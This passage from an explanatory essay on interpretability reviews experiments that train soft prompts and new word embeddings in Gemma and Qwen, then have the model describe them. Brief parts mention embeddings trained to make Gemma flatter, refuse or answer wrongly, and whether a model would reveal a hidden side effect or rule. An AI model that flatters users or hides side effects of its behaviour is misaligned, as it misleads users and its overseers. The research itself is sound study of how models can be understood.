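The features that the framed "Be concise" prompt shares with the written instruction include ones labelled as conciseness and brevity, while the ordinary prompt mostly activated features for anomalies and noise. But the 36 shared features are only 7% of the 532, so the framed prompt is far from reproducing the instruction's activations. Some of the overlap may come from the frame, because one shared feature responds to the position of a command verb, and "Be ___" contains a command verb whatever word fills the blank. Testing an unrelated word in the same frame would show how many of the shared features come from the vectors themselves.

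Maher suggests that Gemma can describe the framed prompts because their internal states resemble those of ordinary text. The Spanish prompts fit this explanation less well. Their framed and unframed versions were much closer in reconstruction error than those in the "Be concise" test, yet Gemma still couldn't describe the unframed version properly. The frame may help in another way, by training the vectors to act as part of an instruction that the model can refer to.

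The third target had no written instruction. Maher turned Gemma from a helpful assistant into a brooding literary narrator by adding a fixed vector to its internal states, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. This time the framed prompt did worse than the ordinary one, closing 66% of the gap compared with 76%. Gemma described the framed prompt with instructions such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", a name it had made up.

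These descriptions are harder to judge because there is no original instruction to compare them with. Running Gemma with "Emulate J.G. Ballard." would show how much of the gap that description closes, but Maher doesn't report this result. The features don't settle this either. The ones that responded most to the added vector were about tone, and neither soft prompt activated them. The framed prompt shared more features partly because it activated more in total, 92 compared with 21.

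The evidence comes from one model and three targets, two of which were instructions that take only a few words to state. None of the three target behaviours had a hidden side effect, so the experiment does not test whether Gemma would reveal one.

### New words for language models

The idea of training a vector inside ordinary sentences is older. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed it for language models in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) and called it neologism learning. As in textual inversion, they train only the new word's embedding, so the model's behaviour is unchanged on prompts that don't contain the word.

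Hewitt and colleagues later tested the method on the same Gemma model that Maher used. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to 700 questions, with the new word in the blank, and collected three sets of responses that had the desired quality, such as flattery or brevity. The loss falls when Gemma makes these responses more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to its usual ones. Hewitt and colleagues asked what the word means only after training, although Maher describes the training sentences themselves as such questions. Their training sentence is still a frame, so it fits Maher's explanation.

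Some results were far from the averages given earlier, which were 92% of the gap closed with the new words and 83% with Gemma's descriptions of them. A word that made Gemma use "like" more often closed 103% of the gap, slightly overshooting the training examples, but its description closed only 32%. For refusals, the word closed 95% and its description 76%. For wrong answers, the figures were 103% and 127%.

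The 83% may also overstate how well Gemma can explain the words. Hewitt and colleagues asked it twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could sometimes have inferred the word's effect from the way Gemma answered. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often in its answers.

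Single-word synonyms did much worse. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25% of the gap on average. Several of these synonyms seem to come from the words the embeddings started at before training. The embedding for short answers started at "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for using "like" started at "single" and produced "solitary" and "lone". Starting words often remain the nearest words after training, and they seem to have affected Gemma's explanations too. But training can override the starting word. The embedding for long answers also started at "accurate", but its synonyms included "extensive" and "lengthy".

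The frame also did not stop some of the new embeddings from becoming unusually long, so Hewitt and colleagues tried a penalty that kept the embeddings' lengths near 1. The penalty improved results somewhat when they trained with several different frames.

Hewitt and colleagues did not compare their words with soft prompts placed at the start, but Berthon and colleagues did, using 20 vectors for each. They taught a small Qwen model new operations on digits, such as shifting every digit one place to the right. The vectors either replaced the operation's name inside the prompt or came at the start. Both placements were nearly perfect on combinations of operations like those in training. When the new operation was combined with an operation left out of training, only the vectors that replaced the name worked consistently.

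More varied training also helped. For one new operation, accuracy on pairs that included an operation left out of training averaged 36% after training on the new operation alone, and 85% after training on combinations of up to three. Using more than 20 vectors lowered accuracy on these unfamiliar combinations, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed nearly perfect. Berthon and colleagues did not ask the model to describe the vectors, but their results agree with SEARLE's in that a learned vector becomes more like a word when training makes it work alongside many others.

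### When readability has a cost

Let $R$ be the set of prompts that count as readable, by whatever standard. The best readable prompt can never have a lower training loss than the best prompt overall:

$$\min_{P \in R} L(P) \;\ge\; \min_{P} L(P)$$

The two sides are equal if at least one of the best prompts is readable. In that case, requiring readability need not raise the training loss, and an unreadable result comes from the search method used in training. Readable prompts can also do better on new data, because the inequality only concerns the training loss.

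"Be concise" has a perfect readable solution. The target is Gemma's behaviour with that instruction, so the embedding of "concise" in the frame "Be ___" matches it exactly. Ordinary training still ended at an unreadable embedding, so the obstacle in this case was clearly the training.

For other targets, prompts made of words do seem to work less well. Human-written descriptions of an object did worse than a single pseudo-word, and in Genewein and colleagues' coin-toss experiments, no hard prompt matched a soft prompt of the same length.

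The trade-off that Patel and colleagues measured also depends on the model. DistilGPT2 is small and was not trained to follow instructions, so a clear request to classify film reviews might not have worked well even if the search had found it. Gemma's chat version was trained to follow such requests, so many more readable prompts work on it. The trade-off could therefore be smaller in newer models, though nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one.

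A description is easier to produce than a readable prompt, because it does not have to produce the behaviour itself. InSPEcT and the trained translator describe soft prompts without changing how they are trained, so they do not reduce performance. Framing changes the training, and it lost ten points on the literary narrator. This may be because the frame excludes behaviour that does not fit into an instruction, or because four vectors that have to work in several frames need more training.

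Training the framed narrator prompt for longer and with more vectors could separate these explanations. If the prompt reached 76% and Gemma's descriptions stayed as clear, the loss would come from training and not from readability. Adding a hidden rule to some of the prompts would test whether the clear descriptions are also complete.
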